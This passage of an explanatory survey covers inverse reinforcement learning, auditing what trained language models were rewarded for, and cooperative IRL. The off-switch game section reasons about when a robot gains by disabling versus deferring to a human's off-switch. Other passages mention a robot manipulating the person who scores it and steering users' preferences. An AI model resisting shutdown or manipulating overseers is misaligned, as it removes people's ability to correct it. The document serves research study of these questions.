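PARED gives one reward for a whole answer, so it doesn't show which part of the answer was good. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) extract a reward for each token from a fine-tuned model. They treat the model as a soft-optimal demonstrator with γ = 1 and a noise level of 1. The formula from Cao and colleagues then gives log π(a | s) as one of the rewards that explain the model's behaviour, where s is the text so far and a is the next token. Li and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IRL, which agrees with Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result for deterministic environments.

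This reward has a practical flaw. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every extra token tends to lower the total, and a model trained on it learns to stop early. If each token has a probability of 0.5, an answer of ten tokens scores −6.9 and an answer of a hundred scores −69. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that the same model gave the token halfway through fine-tuning:

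r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_halfway(a | s)

A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and one that became less likely gets a negative reward. Subtracting the halfway model changes the reward in a way that potential shaping cannot. The new reward measures what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning, which may differ from what the demonstrators were trying to achieve.

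Li and colleagues illustrate it with a problem that asks how much Eliza earns in 45 hours if she makes $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime. They took a correct solution and changed the overtime rate from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while most of the other tokens kept about the same reward.

They then used this reward to further train four fine-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same 100,000 prompts. GPT-4o compared the new models' answers with those of the original fine-tuned models on three sets of test prompts, and the new models won 55.2% to 66.8% of the time. Without the halfway model, 11 of the 12 win rates fell below 50%. Giving the whole reward at the end of the answer worked nearly as well for three of the models, but for Mistral 7B it reduced the win rate on one test from 61.0% to 46.6%.

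The reward comes entirely from the model's own probabilities, so this training adds no new information about what a good answer is. It probably works by moving the model further in the direction that fine-tuning had already taken it. That would also explain why the best version to compare the final model against came from about halfway through fine-tuning, since a much earlier version differs from the final one in too many ways and a much later one hardly differs at all.

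### Inferring what a trained model was rewarded for

An auditor can also treat a trained model as the demonstrator and look for a reward that explains its answers. Patel, Bou and colleagues (*Learning from Failures*, 2025) tested this on models whose reward they knew. They trained small models of 135 to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave each model prompts likely to provoke toxic text and collected 20,000 pairs of continuations, one from before this training and one from after. The inferred reward should score the continuation from after training higher.

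Failure-aware IRL gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It fits a correction using only those pairs and requires a wider gap between their scores. Researchers can find these failures from the scores, or from toxicity labels if those are available.

The table gives results for the 410-million-parameter model. F1 and AUC measure how well the inferred reward works as a classifier, and higher is better. The last column gives the distance between the inferred reward and the true reward, ignoring differences in scale or an added constant. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for the exact opposite.

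| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, without labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

In the figures Patel and colleagues report, the version without labels was the best classifier, but its reward was further from the true one than that of either standard method. The maximum-margin version shows the same pattern. These results contradict Patel and colleagues' statement that the version without labels came closest to the true reward. The versions that did come closer used toxicity labels, and an auditor who doesn't know what a model was trained for wouldn't know which labels to collect.

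Patel and colleagues also prove that their extra requirements rule out some of the rewards that standard IRL allows. Any extra requirement can do that, and the true reward may be among those ruled out. If both continuations are harmless, the toxicity classifier scores them almost equally, but failure-aware IRL still requires a wide gap between their rewards. That gap then has to come from some other difference, such as style. In line with this, the method lost its advantage when few pairs contained one toxic text and one harmless one.

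An inferred reward can evidently be good enough to train on even when it describes the original reward poorly. When Patel and colleagues used their inferred rewards to detoxify a model, about 6% of its output was toxic, compared with 9% for a reward from standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

Such a reward isn't yet a trustworthy account of a model's aims. As the ambiguity theorems suggest, rewards that match on these prompts may differ on others, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may miss the model's broader preferences. They could measure the error only because they had chosen the true reward themselves, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model can't do.

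Even the exact training reward might not describe what the model learned. A model trained against a toxicity classifier may have learned to avoid certain words, whatever they mean in context. An auditor could check this by testing the model on a politely worded insult and a harmless sentence that quotes a swear word. If the model readily writes the insult but avoids the quotation, "avoids toxicity" is the wrong description of its behaviour, even if a toxicity reward fits the original 20,000 pairs well.

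## Is a recovered reward the same as what a person values?

An auditor who doubts an inferred reward can test the language model on new sentences. A reward inferred from a person's behaviour is harder to check, and mistakes could matter more, because some researchers hope to build machines that act on such rewards. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. What people do reflects what they want.
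2. A reward function can summarise what they want.
3. A machine that optimises that reward function will serve them.

Stuart Russell has done the most to develop this argument. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he named IRL as one way machines could learn human values. A household robot that watches its owner grind beans and steam milk every morning, for instance, should learn that the owner values coffee. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell supports the second premise by pointing out that a reward can define a complicated task concisely, so inferring one can explain complicated behaviour concisely. In backgammon, for example, the reward is zero until the game ends, and then a number between −192 and 192.

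Russell doesn't accept the argument as stated. He applies the first premise only "to the extent that our values are revealed in our behavior", and he rejects the idea that a robot should simply adopt the reward it infers.

### Does behaviour reflect what people want?

A person's actions don't always reveal what they value. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses without meaning to. He thinks robots will need much better models of human thinking to learn from irrational behaviour. He also hopes they can learn from books and films, which record how people react to what others do. Such reactions could show that most people disapprove of theft even though some people steal. But people sometimes praise things they don't value, so their reactions don't always reveal their values either.

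Paul Christiano argues that more data would not solve the problem. In a post on the "easy goal inference problem", he imagines an observer who has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and who must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

The table contains far more than a set of demonstrations. For example, it would show what the courier would do after hearing about route D, so the observer could tell whether the courier dislikes the route or doesn't know about it. But a machine that followed the table would only copy the person, mistakes included. To do better, it has to know which entries are mistakes, and predictive accuracy can't identify them, because the table already predicts everything the person would do. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's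 errors "the main affair". Armstrong and Mindermann make much the same point formally by proving that any reward fits any behaviour given a suitable planner.

An error model could be based on resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest building this idea into the behavioural model. An observer would then give more weight to decisions that someone had thought about for longer, and could explain a habit as a way to avoid the effort of planning. Resource rationality is still an assumption about people, and it helps only with errors that come from saving effort.

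### Narrow and ambitious value learning

These difficulties matter less when the machine has a limited job. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two kinds of learning. In narrow value learning, the machine learns the aims someone is pursuing in a task, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. In ambitious value learning, it learns the person's preferences over long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them after the person has died. Ambitious value learning requires answers to questions people are uncertain or inconsistent about, such as how to weigh their own welfare against others' welfare.

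Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* defines narrow value learning by its results, as producing the behaviour we want in some domain without expecting it to generalise to new circumstances. Shah puts most IRL in this category, including the early feature-matching algorithms. Feature matching may not qualify under Christiano's definition, which requires the learner to discover the person's aims. The dispatcher can use feature matching to train a second courier without discovering whether the first one likes the park. The method can therefore get a task done without establishing even what the demonstrator wanted from that task.

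Christiano's post on Arbital supports this reading. He describes the 2004 algorithm's reward as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from imitators. He also accepts "reward function" as a reasonable name, since the classifier should move towards a test for successful, human-like performance. But he considers the method a form of imitation, which can't outperform the expert.

To address this, Christiano proposed keeping imitation but having the demonstrator avoid behaviour the machine can't copy. In his video-game example, the program can't learn to collect stars, so the player would stop collecting them and try to score well without playing in a recognisably human way. He also argued that imitation needn't be limited to human ability, because demonstrators could use AI systems.

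Narrow value learning may achieve more than it first appears to, because people have some fairly clear long-term aims, such as staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want. A machine that learned those aims could pursue them without settling every question about what is good. Christiano acknowledges that this requires a robust understanding of ideas such as "meaningful control", and that nobody yet understands well how narrow methods would help to control very capable systems.

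### Matching and optimising

Suppose an observer infers weights ŵ when the true weights are w\*. The amount by which a policy π really outperforms the demonstrator is

w\*·(μ(π) − μ_E) = ŵ·(μ(π) − μ_E) + (w\* − ŵ)·(μ(π) − μ_E)

The first term on the right is the improvement according to the inferred reward, and the second is the error in that estimate. The error is at most the distance between the two sets of weights times the distance between the two sets of feature expectations. Feature matching keeps the distance between feature expectations below ε, so even badly wrong weights cause little loss. This is why the 2004 guarantee doesn't require the true reward. A machine that only optimises ŵ has no such limit on that distance, and errors in the weights matter more the further it moves from the demonstrated behaviour.

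In the courier example, the observer split the motorway's true weight of 1.79 equally between the motorway and the filling station. Suppose the feature counts filling stations, and another city has a motorway with none and a back-street route that passes five. The inferred reward gives the back streets 4.5 and the motorway 0.90, while the true scores are 0 and 1.79. The machine would take the back streets, although the courier would prefer the motorway.

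Searching through more plans makes errors in the inferred reward more likely to affect the choice. If ten plans are equally good and the inferred reward misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring plan is overrated by about 1.5 on average. With a thousand plans, the average rises to about 3.2. When plans differ in quality, a better planner also finds better ones, so more planning ability isn't always worse. In an essay for Edge, Russell wrote that we don't yet understand how much the danger from small errors in a machine's values grows as its decision-making improves.

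Matching the first courier is safer only where it is possible. In a city without a motorway, the second courier has nothing to match and has to make some judgement about what the first courier wanted.

### A machine that knows it doesn't know

Russell and his colleagues dealt with the third premise by changing the machine's goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in inferring a person's reward and then optimising it. First, the robot adopts the person's reward as its own, so if its owner wants coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself rather than for the owner. Second, IRL assumes the person acts as if no robot were watching, but a person who wants help has a reason to teach the robot.

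In cooperative IRL (CIRL), a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward. The human knows the reward's parameters, θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over them. Each sees what the other does. The human "knows" the reward only in the sense that she acts as if she does, and she may not be able to write it down.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Suppose also that the robot assumes she is maximising her immediate reward.

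| Human makes | Her immediate reward | Robot's average estimate of θ | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 51.00 |

Making two staples is the expert demonstration, but it makes her preference look much stronger than it is. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. Making one of each is the best strategy whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An ordinary IRL program that watched her do this would wrongly conclude that she valued the two items equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect experienced users to depart from expert demonstrations in order to teach.

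"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports a test of teaching on a simulated grid, where the robot used maximum-entropy IRL. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 random rewards, with either three or ten features, instructive demonstrations gave better results than expert ones on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate. But a program that knew how the robot learned generated the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would teach this way.

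The theory also assumes that the human and robot can agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is unrealistic. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games that doesn't require the human to be rational. In its solutions, the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. Researchers now often call these problems assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work used about ten or fewer possible settings of the reward, compared with about 10⁴⁰⁰ in the paper's Minecraft-like environment.

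### What uncertainty changes

A robot that will never learn more about the reward can optimise its average estimate, as in Bayesian IRL. Uncertainty changes its behaviour when the human's actions can still provide information about the reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies this in a small problem where a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether to switch it off.

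Suppose the robot calculates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true and always decides correctly, letting her decide is worth 6 on average, because she stops the plan only when it is bad. The robot therefore gains by leaving the off-switch alone, even without a rule against disabling it.

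The result depends on the human's judgment and the robot's uncertainty. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 40%. If the robot were 95% sure that its plan was good, the limit would fall to 5%. In this example, the robot benefits from deferring only if the human's probability of error is lower than the probability the robot assigns to its plan being bad.

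A robot can also be confident in the wrong reward. If the true reward isn't among the possibilities it considers, more observations may make it surer of a false one, as with the observer who thought the courier knew about route D. In Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the result that such robots don't harm people on average therefore depends on assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs. His principles allow the machine to remain uncertain forever but don't guarantee that it will be uncertain about the right things.

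CIRL also changes what a reward signal means. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot that receives its reward from a person could do well by manipulating that person into giving the highest score. In Russell's account of CIRL, the score is only evidence about what the person wants, so a robot that corrupts it loses information without gaining anything.

### Can a reward represent values?

CIRL still assumes that a person's values take the form of a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge this assumption. One of their objections is that a sum of rewards for individual steps can't easily express values that depend on history, such as keeping a promise. Russell's example of a gardener also involves history, because smelling a rose once is pleasant but smelling it a hundred times in a row isn't. The usual reply is to put the relevant history into the state. This works for one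 promise, but tracking whether someone has made each of 20 possible promises multiplies the number of states by about a million.

A deeper objection is that some values have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. The person may prefer neither, without considering them equally good. A single reward function can't represent this, because it has to rank one country higher or score them the same. If the scores are the same, a machine that optimises the reward will choose a country once its wages are slightly better, even though the person might still be undecided.

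Some decision theorists reply that gaps in preferences are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose someone has no preference between the free country and the prosperous one, and still has none when the free country comes with an extra £100. They could trade the free country plus £100 for the prosperous one, then trade that for the free country alone, and so lose £100. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a person can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one they have already given up. That rule makes choices depend on past offers, which a reward based only on the present options also can't represent.

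Feature matching partly avoids the problem of incommensurable values, because its guarantee holds for every allowed set of weights. If a person's values fit a range of weights, the apprentice doesn't have to choose among them, though a machine that tries to outperform the person usually has to.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences contain too little information to represent values, because they show which option a person favours but not why. If the courier likes the park road because it is quiet, that preference should disappear when a fairground opens there. An IRL researcher could add quietness to the list of features, but helpfulness is hard to reduce to an observable feature because it depends on the other person's goal and whether the action advanced it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards,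 weighs those standards against one another where possible, and then chooses. They concede that choices alone may not reveal all this. An observer who already struggles to separate wants from errors would have even more to infer, so they suggest using what language models have learned about such concepts from text.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward learning for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another and a reward can represent the result. This includes route planning for the Pittsburgh taxis and Google Maps, but not an assistant that helps with every part of someone's life for years.

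### When values change

People's preferences change over the years. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define CIRL with fixed reward parameters, and Russell suggests requiring the robot to maximise the person's original reward, so that it gains nothing by making the person easier to please. But someone who takes up the violin may come to value music they once found dull, and a robot that maximised their original reward would keep serving their old tastes. If the robot instead followed their current preferences, it might have an incentive to change them. Russell lists changing preferences among the open problems of his approach.

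It can help for a machine to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. If a courier switches to a new route after learning about it, a robot could have anticipated the change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this doesn't cover every case, because what people want can also change through deliberate effort or adaptation to oppressive conditions, without their becoming better informed. Someone has to decide which of these changes a machine should respect.

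*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends this argument, claiming that people partly form their preferences while they interact with AI systems. If so, there may be no finished reward for the observer to recover. A machine judged only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences would get the same score for respecting a user's wishes as for steering the user towards wishes it could satisfy. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly objects that current methods of training language models treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value" for both AI systems and institutions.

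Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer instead to train AI systems to meet standards for their role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant might refuse to manipulate a client even if the client would later be glad to have been manipulated. But people would first have to agree on the standards, and an assistant that met them would still need to work out what its client wanted from the task.
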